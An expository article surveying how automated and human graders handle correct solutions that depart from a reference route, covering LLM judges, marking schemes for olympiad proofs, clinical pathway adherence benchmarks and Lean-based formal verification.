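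The example gives a formula for the velocity of a fluid and asks for its vorticity, or local rotation, at a point where x = 1.3. The reference solution evaluates two derivatives there, −1.3 and 2.6, and subtracts the first from the second to get 3.9. The candidate solution subtracts the derivatives as formulas to get 3x, then calculates 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. The judge correctly ruled the two separate values "not needed", but the candidate still scored only 1/3. Under the convention Yang and colleagues used for competition problems, the two solutions would probably count as the same route, since they differ only in when they insert the numbers. Coverage can evidently penalise differences much smaller than the one between Routes A and B.

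The vorticity solution scored 1/3 because EngTrace gives credit only for milestones marked "reached". Gull and colleagues tested a more generous rule that also credits milestones marked "not needed". They multiplied 88 milestone values by 1.37 to produce false values that the solutions didn't contain. The judge marked none of these "reached" but marked 22 "not needed", so the generous rule would have accepted a quarter of them. The strict rule prevents this, but it denies full credit to valid solutions like the vorticity one.

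Gull and colleagues also report an adjusted coverage that leaves out the milestones ruled "not needed". The vorticity solution would score 1/1 on this measure. The table shows four of the eleven models they tested.

| Model | Final-answer score | Coverage, numbers only | Coverage, with judge | Coverage, adjusted for route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 90.3% | 92.2% | 98.4% |
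| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 86.1% | 89.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 84.7% | 89.2% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 87.2% |

Under number matching, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash differ by about four points, which is statistically significant (p = 0.001). After the adjustment, the difference is 0.2 points and no longer significant. DeepSeek's solutions lost coverage mostly because they took routes that didn't need some of the reference's quantities, not because they failed to reach quantities they did need. Unadjusted coverage would therefore have been a misleading way to compare the two models' reasoning.

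The adjusted coverage figures could be too high or too low. The judge excused a quarter of the altered values, so it probably also excuses some real omissions, which would raise adjusted coverage. It also overlooks some alternative routes, which would lower it. When experts reviewed milestones that the judge had ruled "missing", they concluded in 33 of 96 readings that the solution's route didn't need the milestone.

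Matching values anywhere in a solution also gives accidental credit, as with Route B's 10. To measure this, Gull and colleagues compared each model's wrong answers with the milestones for a version of the same problem with different numbers. Depending on the model, 10–18% of the milestones matched by chance.

A solution can also state the right values but the wrong rule. In one test, the researchers took a correct calculation of a channel's hydraulic radius, which is its area divided by its wetted perimeter, and changed the formula from A/P to P/A without changing the numbers. They planted 60 misstated rules of this kind. The numerical checks caught none of them, and the best of four language-model judges caught 22.

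### When the task requires the route

Departing from the reference is sometimes a mistake. If the counting problem included the instruction "use inclusion–exclusion", Route B would give the right answer without following that instruction. A grader can fairly insist on a route only if the task states that requirement; otherwise, rejecting another valid route is a false rejection.

The same test applies to the form of an answer. In EngTrace, questions from 17 templates specify how to round, so it is fair for the grader to reject accurate values that are not rounded as specified. Of the 240 answers it marked wrong on these templates, 108 were within 0.2% of the target.

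Medical guidelines often prescribe the steps to a decision, and Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* that skipping or reordering them can lead to a decision that looks correct but is unsafe or hard to review. They used GPT-5.2 to turn 2,274 guidelines into decision trees and write a patient case for each path, producing 42,353 cases. The tested model is given the guideline and the case and told to follow the guideline step by step, so a model that reaches the right treatment another way has not followed its instructions.

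A judge model rates how well each step of a response agrees with each step of the reference path. Dynamic time warping, a method for aligning two sequences of different lengths, then finds the alignment with the least disagreement. One step can match several, but the matches must keep both sequences in order. The final score is the average disagreement along the alignment, so 0 is a perfect match. If a three-step reference path begins with a pregnancy test and then a kidney test, a response that swaps the two scores at least 0.5, even though it contains every step.

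Following the path and reaching the right decision were fairly separate abilities. GPT-5.4 followed the paths most closely, with a cost of 28.4%, but only 63.1% of its decisions were correct. Qwen3-235B-A22B made the most correct decisions (75.8%) at a cost of 41.2%. Two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B were equally accurate, at 63.0%, but the one trained to reason at length had a cost of 50.2% and the other 34.3%. If the reference paths are right, this difference is evidence that the reasoning model followed instructions less well, whereas in an ordinary mathematics problem it might only mean that the model took other valid routes.

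The grader may still require parts of a route that the guideline doesn't. Chen and colleagues say that their paths aren't an exhaustive set of clinical workflows. If a guideline calls for both a pregnancy test and a kidney test but doesn't specify which comes first, the alignment penalises one permitted order. They sampled 500 guidelines and found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the paths, but they checked whether the tree, the path and the case were consistent, which wouldn't reveal other permitted orders.

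In the interactive version of the benchmark, the model questions a simulated patient, and the order of its questions counts as its path. A doctor might ask about allergies first, to have the information ready, and still make every decision in the guideline's order. Costs in this version ranged from 56% to 92%, compared with 28% to 51% when the model received the whole case at once, but the benchmark can't separate harmless differences in questioning from real departures from the guideline.

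Nearly half of the reference steps in STEPSTEM are pictures, and a model that can only write text gets zero for all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote only text, averaged 42.9 out of 100 on the problems it answered correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which can draw, averaged 64.7 on the problems it got wrong. The prompt calls for a mixture of text and images, so a text-only solution doesn't follow the instructions. But 269 of the 283 problems have text answers, and a written argument for such an answer can be valid without pictures.

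## Marking schemes for written proofs

A coverage score usually gives every reference step the same weight, so a solution can get most of the credit without the idea that makes the problem hard. Competition examiners avoid this with marking schemes that give most of the points to the decisive steps. Olympiads commonly mark each problem out of 7. Language models now write such schemes as well as apply them, so someone has to spell out for them how an experienced examiner would grade a proof that uses a different method.

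### From official solution to marking scheme

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built ProofBench, a set of competition proofs with experts' marks. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to ProcessBench. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme from the official solution, which it had to treat as correct and authoritative. Each scheme has three parts:

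- Checkpoints worth 7 points in total, with at least 4 for the main idea and critical steps and at most 3 for routine work
- Observations that earn nothing, such as a conjecture without proof or a restatement of the problem
- Deductions for typical mistakes, of which the grader applies only the largest

In one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, students had to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. A published marking scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials lack the same power of x, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial lacks two consecutive powers, and 2 for proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots. The official solution proves the last fact in two ways, and either earns the points. The scheme lists no alternatives to the two middle steps, so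 under a literal reading, a proof that doesn't use them would lose at least 4 of the 7 points.

The experts who reviewed the schemes also commented that partial credit typically followed the official solution and left out other approaches that lead to weaker but still meaningful results. For one olympiad problem, the human examiners' scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the student had proved, while the model-written schemes gave it for steps of the official solution. Students can often reach a bound by several routes, so a scheme that rewards the bound is fairer to students who use other methods than one that rewards a particular lemma.

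The experts still judged about 85% of the final schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. They may have overlooked missing alternatives, however.

### Instructions for proofs by other methods

A grader also needs a rule for proofs that don't follow the scheme. Suppose a scheme built from Route A of the counting problem gives 2 points for counting the even numbers and the multiples of 5, 3 for correcting the double count of the multiples of 10, and 2 for reaching 60. The table shows how many points complete solutions by the other two routes would get under four possible rules.

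| Rule for the grader | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|
| Award only the listed checkpoints | 2 | 2 |
| Use the best of several listed routes (here A and B) | 7 | 2 |
| Match steps to checkpoints with the same logical role | 4 | 4 |
| Match steps, and waive checkpoints the method doesn't need | 7 | 7 |

Route B never counts a number twice, so it has no step equivalent to the correction. A grader that only looks for equivalent steps would therefore give it 4 points.

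Ma and colleagues build the second rule into their schemes. When the official solution allows more than one approach, Gemini must write a separate chain of checkpoints for each, and the grader must "score exactly one chain", the one with the highest subtotal. A student therefore can't add up points from two half-finished attempts. But like grading against several references, this method doesn't cover unlisted or mixed routes. The prompt also instructs Gemini to add chains when a student's submission takes a different approach, but Gemini is given no submissions when it writes the scheme.

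In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used the same framework to train a small model to write proofs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote schemes for about 5,000 olympiad-style problems, and a smaller model's marks served as the training reward. One published scheme, for a geometry problem, has two chains, one relying on a theorem about paired points in a triangle and the other on direct angle calculations. A proof that used coordinates would match neither chain.

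Another of their schemes has only one chain. The problem asks how many pairs of paths between given points on a small grid never meet. Six of the seven points are for steps of one method, which counts all pairs of paths and subtracts those that intersect. A student could instead work across the grid one diagonal at a time, keeping a table of how many pairs have not yet met. This also proves the answer, 1,750, but if the scheme is read literally, the proof earns only the 1 point for the answer.

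For proofs outside the listed chains, Ma and colleagues' main grading prompt combines the third and fourth rules. It ranks mathematical validity above the scheme, which it treats as advisory. The prompt instructs the grader to match the steps of a different method to checkpoints with the same logical role, and not to deduct points for a new order, different lemmas or a correct shortcut. The grader also shouldn't automatically penalize a missing step if the other method makes it unnecessary.

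Qu and colleagues tested two versions of this prompt. The flexible one keeps the instruction not to penalize unnecessary steps. The strict one requires the grader to follow the scheme and "auto-penalize" the omission of any of its steps. The difference appears deliberate, because Qu and colleagues describe the strict version as rejecting solutions that deviate from the scheme. Yet the strict version still includes instructions to match other methods to equivalent checkpoints and to allow different orders and techniques. A grader marking Route B would have to reconcile these instructions, and the mark would depend on which it prioritized.

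A simpler scheme, written by humans for the United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad, gives 7 points to any completely correct solution and lists checkpoints only for incomplete ones, so the route affects only partial credit. Ma and colleagues included this scheme as an example in one version of the scheme-writing prompt they tried. In that version, they suggested a similar rule for model-written schemes, but restricted it to alternative proofs that use "the same underlying idea", which excludes proofs that take a different route. The version they finally chose has no such rule.

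### How the experts marked ProofBench

ProofBench has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem, for a total of 435. Five experts, all with Putnam-level or national olympiad experience, marked the proofs.

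Ma and colleagues told the experts to treat the scheme as a detailed reference for the expected solution "rather than a rigid checklist", so that valid proofs by new methods would get appropriate credit. Two experts marked 41% of the proofs, and their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. They discussed larger differences until they agreed.

These instructions are good evidence of how careful examiners intend to treat unusual proofs, but they don't establish that the experts treated them that way. The experts had the official solution, the marking scheme and an optional assessment by a model, and any of these could have influenced how they judged an unfamiliar argument. Ma and colleagues don't report how many proofs used a different method or whether experts disagreed about those proofs more often.

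The dataset also contains few complete proofs. Even the strongest model scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems, so fewer than about 130 of the 435 proofs are complete or nearly so. Sorting those proofs by method would be manageable and would give a first estimate of how false-rejection rates differ between usual and unusual methods.

### Strict and flexible marking

Ma and colleagues used these marks to compare prompts for automatic graders. They gave every grader the official solution and the scheme. The flexible prompt was the one described above, while the strict prompt required the grader to follow the scheme and omitted the policy on other methods.

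In the table, error is the average distance between the grader's mark and the experts' mark, in points. Bias is the average of the grader's mark minus the experts' mark, so a negative value means the grader marks too low. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the grader puts the proofs of a problem in the same order as the experts and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Grader | Instructions | Error | Bias | Rank agreement |
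|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Flexible | 0.964 | −0.008 | 0.502 |
| o3 | Strict | 1.095 | −0.304 | 0.457 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flexible | 1.342 | +0.626 | 0.529 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Strict | 1.231 | +0.316 | 0.475 |
| o4-mini | Flexible | 1.367 | +0.762 | 0.476 |
| o4-mini | Strict | 1.266 | +0.396 | 0.443 |

Strict instructions increased o3's error and reduced the errors of the other two models. Ma and colleagues conclude that a strong model can reliably match alternative derivations to equivalent checkpoints, while weaker models need firmer guidance to avoid giving too much credit.

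A simpler explanation fits the bias figures. Strict instructions lowered all three graders' marks by similar amounts, between 0.30 and 0.37 points on average. This brought Gemini and o4-mini, which had been too generous, closer to the experts, but it made o3 too harsh because its marks had been almost exactly right on average.

Rank agreement is more informative here, because lowering every mark by the same amount doesn't change the order of the proofs. It fell for all three graders, so strict instructions made even Gemini and o4-mini worse at ranking the proofs of a problem. We would expect this if strictness lowered the marks of some good proofs more than others. But the measure is coarse with only three proofs per problem, and strictness could also have made graders worse at ranking flawed proofs that follow the official route.

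None of these results measure the penalty for using another method, because they aren't broken down by method. An average drop of 0.3 points could mean that every proof loses a little, or that one proof in ten loses 3 points and the rest lose nothing. The second would be a serious problem for anyone who uses an unusual method, and we can't rule it out from the table.

Qu and colleagues ran a similar comparison to choose the grader for their training. They used 438 human-marked solutions to 22 problems from MathArena, an evaluation platform that Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Their measure removes any general harshness by comparing each mark with the average for the same problem:

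advantage = mark for the solution − average mark for all solutions to that problem

The error is the average distance between the grader's advantages and those of the human markers. When GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, was the grader, the error was 1.43 with the flexible prompt and 1.21 with the strict one. A general lowering of marks can't explain this improvement, so strictness helped this grader tell solutions apart.

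The strict prompt may still have unfairly marked down proofs that used other methods. Wrongly giving 0 to one perfect proof out of the 438 raises the error by at most about 0.03, so the strict prompt could have rejected several such proofs and still had a lower overall error because it marked flawed proofs more accurately.

Following the scheme isn't enough to make a grader accurate either. The worst of the five prompts Qu and colleagues tested, with an error of 1.57, was also very strict. It presented the scheme as the steps of a correct proof, which any model should follow.

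Qu and colleagues then tested the strict prompt with and without an official solution, on proofs more like those in their training data. Adding the solution raised the error from 1.19 to 1.26, so they left the solution out. They appear to have used the strict prompt for the training rewards too, although they say only that they adapted a prompt from Ma and colleagues.

### Removing or replacing the scheme

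If marking schemes can make unusual proofs lose credit, an obvious remedy is to grade without them. Ma and colleagues tested graders given the official solution, the marking scheme, both or neither.

| Grader's materials | o3: error | o3: bias | Gemini 2.5 Pro: error | Gemini 2.5 Pro: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution and scheme | 0.964 | −0.008 | 1.342 | +0.626 |
| Scheme only | 1.069 | −0.381 | 1.142 | +0.151 |
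| Solution only | 1.330 | +0.478 | 1.910 | +1.285 |
| Neither | 1.680 | +0.924 | 2.107 | +1.496 |

Without a marking scheme or an official solution, both graders gave far too much credit. The marking scheme reduced this more than the official solution did, probably because it specifies how much an incomplete argument is worth.

The second row doesn't show that removing the official solution makes o3 harsher, because the prompts also differed. Graders with only the scheme had to follow it exactly, while graders with both the scheme and the official solution got the flexible prompt. The stricter wording could account for most of the drop in bias, since it had a similar effect when the official solution was present.

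The extra credit went mainly to bad proofs. On proofs that the experts marked 0 to 2, o3 without materials gave 1.7 points too many on average. Of the 20 proofs whose marks differed most with and without the materials, 80% were well presented but had fundamental logical errors. Without the materials, o3 gave one Putnam proof 7 points, but with them it found the fatal flaw and gave 1.

On proofs that the experts marked 5 to 7, o3 gave 0.8 points more with the materials than without them. A scheme therefore doesn't generally lower marks for good proofs, and may help a grader recognise that an argument is complete. Unusual proofs could still have lost marks without the average showing it, if most of the good proofs followed the official route.

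Ma and colleagues also replaced the schemes while keeping o3 and the flexible instructions. o3's error rose from 0.964 to 1.156 with a second set that Gemini wrote from the same prompt, and to 1.196 with schemes that o3 wrote itself. Both increases are larger than the effect of strict instructions on o3.

These results don't establish that the original schemes were better. (One of the paper's tables calls these schemes human, but Gemini wrote them.) The experts had used the original schemes when marking, so a grader with the same scheme would agree with them more often about how to divide the points. Part of its apparent accuracy is therefore agreement on a convention. If a scheme undervalued a method and the experts partly followed it, a grader that made the same mistake would look more accurate.

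### Resemblance to the expected solution

ProofGrader, the best grader that Ma and colleagues built, gives o3 the official solution, the marking scheme and flexible instructions, then takes the median of five marks. Its error was 0.926. It marked 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. To find out why, Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs on which its marks differed most from the experts'.

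Some proofs got too much credit because their sections and lemmas matched the marking scheme, even though their central claim was false. A grader that rewards this resemblance will overrate bad proofs in the expected form and may underrate good proofs that take a different form.

Other proofs got too little credit. A proof by R1 began with wrong equations, then restarted and reached a valid conclusion. Human markers judged the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempt and gave a very low mark. In another case, o3 used a valid coordinate approach to a geometry problem but mislabeled one point, and ProofGrader treated everything that depended on the point as unjustified. Both cases show that a grader can be much harsher than a human examiner on a proof whose main ideas are sound, though neither shows a penalty for the method itself.

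Graders can also miss mistakes when a proof uses an unusual or laborious method. An experienced evaluator checked some proofs by Qu and colleagues' model and disagreed strongly with the automatic grader, Gemini 3 Pro, on only one, a computation-heavy solution to a 2025 IMO problem. The evaluator judged it incorrect because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps, while Gemini had given it a higher score. Telling graders to be open to other methods doesn't help them check long calculations.

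Marks may also depend on the habits of the model that wrote the proof. With the official solution and scheme, Gemini marked its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average, R1's 0.45 too high and o3's 0.09 too low. Self-preference may not fully explain this, because o3 and R1 also overrated Gemini's proofs more than o3's. One possible reason is that Gemini also wrote the schemes, so its proofs may have resembled them more closely. Ma and colleagues don't test this, but marking the same proofs with schemes by several models would test it directly.

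### Fitting the scheme to the solution

Instead of asking a grader to stretch one scheme over every method, a program can first look for a known solution that resembles the candidate. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, collected many human solutions from an online problem-solving forum and graded each candidate in five stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorts the human solutions to the problem into clusters of similar ones.
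2. It finds the cluster most like the candidate.
3. It breaks a solution from that cluster into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides 7 points among these to make a marking scheme.
5. It looks for errors in the candidate and marks it with the scheme.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested variants of this process on two sets of solutions. One has 385 solutions by various models to 2025 olympiad problems, which human judges had marked for MathArena. The other has 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro to hard problems from IMO shortlists. These were marked on a four-point scale, and the researchers converted the marks to the olympiad scale. The table gives the average error in points.

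| Grader | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, no reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Nearest human solution, no scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Scheme from the nearest solution | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Same, with more points for ideas that are hard to find | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Same, with points for intermediate results | 1.26 | 1.20 |

The gains are large, but they are measured against a poor single-pass grader. Giving every solution the average mark would have produced smaller errors, about 1.87 and 1.68. The single-pass grader separated complete solutions from incomplete ones well, but failed mainly on partial credit because it gave weak solutions too many points.

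Most of the improvement on MathArena came from the scheme, since a similar human solution alone reduced the error only from 2.32 to 2.27. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't test the five-stage process with an arbitrary reference in place of the nearest one, so the results don't show how much it helps to match the scheme to the candidate's route. This matching is the feature that should protect unusual solutions.

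The last variant in the table also seems promising for grading proofs that use other methods. It gives credit for proving the same intermediate statement as the reference, or an equivalent one, by any argument. Two routes may share such statements even if their steps differ. But Routes A and B of the counting problem share nothing before the answer, so this variant wouldn't help a student who gets only partway along Route B when the scheme is based on Route A.

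The program can only match a proof to an approach that a human has posted. If a proof resembles none of the clusters, the program, as described, still picks the nearest one and builds a marking scheme from it. Grades for the most original proofs therefore depend most on how flexibly the grader applies a scheme written for a different approach.

The grading stage adds another risk. Gemini looks for errors directly and for contradictions between the candidate and the reference, and it treats a contradiction as proof that the candidate is wrong at that step. This is sound in principle, because two true statements about the same objects under the same assumptions can't contradict each other. It can also catch errors that are hard to see in the candidate alone.

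A contradiction between two solutions may be only apparent. A proof by contradiction that √2 is irrational can begin by supposing that √2 equals a fraction, which is a valid step even though it contradicts any correct reference. Two solutions may also use the same letter for different quantities. If n is how many numbers are divisible by 2 or 5 in one solution to the counting problem and how many are not in another, n = 60 and n = 40 are both correct. A careful grader can resolve such cases by checking what each statement assumes, but they arise more often between different derivations than between different wordings of the same one.

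The rule also depends on the reference being correct. Qu and colleagues, who drew some of their training problems from the same forum, used a model to remove problems whose solutions had substantial logical gaps. Mahdavi and colleagues don't report how often their grader relied on a contradiction, or how often it was right to. Under a safer rule, the grader would examine the step when it found a contradiction, and deduct points only after identifying the error.

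### Marking in a university course

The most direct report of graders marking down other methods comes from a computer science course. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a language-model grader independently marked 30 students' answers to one assignment's hardest proof question, which had five dependent parts.

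The automatic grader consisted of three copies of OpenAI's o3-mini. Two chose marks, and the third picked the better choice. All three had the problem, the marking scheme and the instructor's solution. They were told that a student's solution didn't have to match the instructor's, and this was emphasized in the grading prompt.

The course's schemes also don't appear to favor any particular method. A published sample gives full marks for a correct outline with each step carried out in appropriate detail, and lower marks for partial progress. It doesn't mention any specific lemma or intermediate result.

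The grader still sometimes compared a student's work directly with the instructor's solution and gave a lower mark when the approach differed significantly. This is direct evidence that the problem can occur despite a neutral scheme and an explicit instruction. Mahinpei and colleagues don't report how often it happened, so their finding can't be used to estimate the false-rejection rate for other methods.

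The agreement figures don't isolate the effect either. They give the share of answers for which two graders chose the same mark.

| Graders | Solution quality, all parts | Solution quality, last part | Writing quality, all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teaching assistants | 86.7% | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| Graduate assistant and model | 67.3% | 33.3% | 82.0% |
| Undergraduate assistant and model | 62.7% | 33.3% | 78.7% |

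On the last part, the model agreed with each assistant on only 10 of the 30 answers, while the assistants agreed with each other on 28. According to Mahinpei and colleagues, the model also disagreed because it often judged real mistakes more severely than the assistants did, and because it demanded steps that the course allowed students to skip. When the assistants disagreed with each other, it was often because one had missed an error.

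Removing the instructor's solution might have reduced the comparisons, but an earlier test by the researchers gives little reason to expect better marks overall. Including the solution raised agreement with human graders on solution quality from 35% to 40% for long proofs, and from 48% to 52% for those without mistakes. The samples were small and the uncertainty was large. o3-mini is also an old model now, and a stronger one may follow the instruction about other methods more reliably.

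Mahinpei and colleagues observe that the assistants used discretion, for example by accepting skipped steps and interpreting what a student meant. This could help a student with an unusual proof if the assistant can fill in the missing reasoning. It could also hurt the student, since an assistant who knows one method well may find it easier to fill gaps in that method than in another. The study didn't compare the assistants' marks for different methods, so we can't tell from it which effect is stronger.

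### Judging validity without a scheme

A grader that only decides whether a proof is valid doesn't need to divide points among the steps of an expected solution. Mahdavi and colleagues describe the Open Proof Corpus as a collection of human and model proofs with experts' comments and a yes-or-no label for validity. Under this scheme, two complete proofs get the same mark whatever their methods, provided the judge can follow both.

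Labels that only mark a proof correct or incorrect are less useful for selecting good proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and compared ways of choosing the best one. The chosen proofs averaged 2.48 out of 7 when o3 labeled each proof correct or incorrect, and 4.14 with ProofGrader. A perfect selector would have reached 4.62. The labels did badly partly because they can't rank the accepted proofs or distinguish a nearly complete proof from a worthless one when both are rejected.

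A grader could combine the two approaches, as the human scheme that gives 7 points for any correct solution does. It would first decide whether the proof is valid by whatever method it uses, and use checkpoints only if it isn't. Mahdavi and colleagues found that a single-pass grader recognises complete solutions well, which supports this order. The danger is that a fluent but wrong proof could pass the first stage and get full marks, like the Putnam proof to which o3 gave 7 points.

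Ma and colleagues tested a related design in which the grader first judged whether a proof was correct and listed its errors, then used this assessment to choose a mark. This design reduced o4-mini's error from 1.367 to 1.245 but raised o3's from 0.964 to 1.065. They didn't give automatic full marks to proofs that passed the first stage or report results by proof method, so the combined rule's effect on unusual proofs is still unknown.

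Dekoninck and colleagues have largely moved away from marking written proofs. MathArena used to have human experts or competition juries mark models' proofs, but retired those tests because models had nearly mastered them and might have seen the problems in training. One of its current tests avoids having to judge alternative valid proofs by asking models to prove statements known to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to decide whether the model claimed one. On 100 responses, the judge agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time. This test measures how often models make false claims, but not how well they write valid proofs. To measure that ability, MathArena now requires proofs in Lean, because Dekoninck and colleagues consider model judges potentially biased on such difficult tasks and human marking slow and expensive.

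## Formal proof checkers

With MathArena's switch to Lean, people and models no longer have to judge whether every inference in a proof holds, which is the hardest part of marking it. The theorem and the proof must both be written in Lean's formal language, where a writer can't skip a step with "clearly" or "similarly". Most people and models write the proof as a list of tactics, which are short commands such as "split into cases" or "simplify both sides". Lean expands these into a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each inference follows from fixed rules, so a faulty tactic can't get an invalid proof accepted.

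The counting problem becomes this statement, in which the vertical bars mean "the number of elements in":

|{n : 1 ≤ n ≤ 100, and 2 divides n or 5 divides n}| = 60

Each of the three routes gives a formal proof of it:

- Route A calls the even numbers E and the multiples of 5 F, and applies the general rule |E ∪ F| + |E ∩ F| = |E| + |F|. The three known counts are 10, 50 and 20, so |E ∪ F| = 60.
- Route B proves that 40 of the 100 numbers lie outside the set, so 60 lie inside.
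- Route C has Lean evaluate the condition for every number from 1 to 100, count the successes and compare the total with 60.

The kernel accepts all three because each proves the same statement, and it has no reference solution or marking scheme to compare them with. A writer can also mix routes, for example by following Route B but having Lean count the 40 numbers by evaluation. The miscount that happens to reach 60 fails because it requires a proof that there are 10 multiples of 5 up to 100, and no such proof exists.

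Automatic graders usually add their own checks. Lean lets writers leave a gap in a proof with a placeholder called sorry, and add axioms, which could include the theorem itself. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a wrapper called SafeVerify, which rejects a submission that uses either device or proves a different theorem from the agreed one. SafeVerify also bans native_decide, a command that evaluates a claim by running compiled code, to guard against compiler errors, which the kernel can't check. The ban mainly affects exhaustive arguments like Route C when they are too large for the kernel to evaluate.

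### Limits that depend on the route

Suppose the problem covered the numbers up to a trillion. Route A would hardly change, since it would add 500 billion and 200 billion and subtract 100 billion. Route C would need a trillion separate checks and run out of time or memory. Route C's argument would still be valid, but a grader with a time limit would reject it.

Missing library results can have a similar effect. Formal proofs rely on libraries of earlier theorems, and a method is much easier to formalize if the library already contains its main tools. Someone who uses Euler's function φ for Route B can cite the library's definition and theorems if they exist. Otherwise, they have to define the function and prove its properties first, and a proof that takes two lines on paper may take pages in Lean.

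Most solutions reach a checker by translation from ordinary language, and some kinds of mathematics translate more easily than others. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, say that Lean expresses algebra and number theory well but may struggle with geometry and combinatorics. If a problem has both an algebraic and a geometric solution, the algebraic one is probably easier to certify. For a valid informal solution, the chance of acceptance is roughly:

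P(accepted) = P(faithful translation) × P(prover succeeds after a faithful translation)

In a hypothetical system, a translator might handle 95% of solutions that take a usual route and 80% of those that take an unusual one, and a prover might then complete 95% and 60% of those translations, respectively. The system would accept about 90% of the usual solutions and 48% of the unusual ones, a gap of about 42 percentage points, even though the kernel made no mistakes.

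A failed attempt to prove a step doesn't show that the step is false. To show that, the grader has to prove the step's negation. For example, Lean can easily disprove "there are 10 multiples of 5 up to 100" by counting them. If the grader can prove neither the step nor its negation, the right verdict is "unknown".

Some theorems that a prover fails to prove at first are proved later. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model proved 82.4% of 244 competition theorems from the miniF2F collection within 32 attempts each, and 88.9% within 8,192. A grader that stopped after 32 attempts and treated the remaining theorems as false would have been wrong about at least 16 of them. The model also proved 49 of the 658 theorems (about 7%) in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition. By September 2026, Leang and colleagues could cite success rates of 70%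 on PutnamBench and 99.2% on miniF2F.

Formal proof was also harder than informal problem-solving for the models of early 2025. On 15 problems from the AIME, an American competition with numerical answers, DeepSeek-V3 answered 8 correctly by reasoning in ordinary language and taking a majority vote. The specialised prover was given the correct answers and only had to prove them, but it succeeded on 6. The comparison is approximate because some of the 8 answers may have rested on flawed reasoning.

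### Formalising an informal solution

Safe, a system built by Liu and colleagues, checks an informal solution one step at a time. A language model turns each step into a small Lean theorem. If the step transforms one inequality into another, the old inequality becomes the assumption and the new one becomes the conclusion. A prover then tries to prove the theorem, and the step gets one of four labels.

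| Label | What it shows about the step |
|---|---|
| No check needed | Nothing, since the step only repeats or summarises |
| Translation failed | Nothing, since the idea may be hard to express in Lean or the translator may have made an error |
| Translated and proved | The step is valid if the translation is faithful |
| Translated but not proved | The step may be false, mistranslated or too hard for the prover |

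Liu and colleagues found that existing provers could prove more than 80% of such theorems in a limited number of attempts. The rest include false steps and mistranslations as well as true steps that the provers couldn't prove, so they are not all false rejections. Measuring false rejections would require running the system on steps that people had already judged valid. If every step must pass, a prover that has an independent 80% chance of proving each valid step would accept only about 11% of valid ten-step solutions.

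Liu and colleagues use a small neural network to turn the sequence of labels into a score for the whole solution, so a solution with an unproved step can still score well. They then combine this score with one from an ordinary process reward model (PRM). The network receives only the labels, so it can't distinguish a combinatorial argument that is hard to express in Lean from one that can't be translated because it is nonsensical. If failed translations usually accompany wrong answers in the training data, the network will learn to score both low. The PRM's score may correct this, but only if the PRM handles the unfamiliar argument better.

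*LeanTutor* (2025) describes a tutoring system for proofs in basic arithmetic that has a stricter format for translated steps. Its translator must turn each of the student's steps into a single Lean tactic and receives lists of the available theorems and tactics. It may be unable to express a valid step that combines three inferences in one sentence or uses a result that isn't on the list. The prompt can also include the staff solution in Lean as an example. This should help with notation, but the translator could copy the nearest staff step instead of translating the student's. The system would then check a proof that the student never gave, which could hide an error or introduce one.

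In Magenta, a system by Leang and colleagues, one model solves the problem in ordinary language and another writes a Lean theorem stating that the answer is correct, without translating the individual steps. A judge model checks that the theorem matches the problem. A prover then tries to prove it, using the informal solution as a plan. If Lean rejects the proof, the judge model decides whether the fault lies in the mathematics or in the Lean code. The prover tries again with the same solution after a coding error, but the first model solves the problem afresh after a mathematical one. In one case, feedback about a mathematical error led the model to correct π⁷ to π⁶.

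With four different models as the solver, Magenta produced verified answers to all 93 problems from three recent competition sets. The smallest solver, with 7 billion parameters, scored on average 25.8 percentage points higher than it did alone. With this solver, Magenta also solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Magenta accepts any proof of the answer, even one that departs from the informal plan. This allows for unusual routes, but it also means that Magenta certifies only the answer, not the informal derivation. If the solver gave the miscount that reaches 60, the prover could evaluate the statement by Route C, and Magenta would return a valid certificate with the faulty solution. That is harmless if the user only wants the answer, but training a model on the returned solutions would reward the miscount.

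A perfect final score doesn't show whether the judge correctly identifies the cause of failed proofs. If the prover fails on a valid but unusual solution and the judge wrongly attributes the failure to the mathematics, the solver may switch to a more familiar method and still reach a verified answer, so the problem counts as solved even though the system discarded a valid derivation.

### Rewards for following a plan

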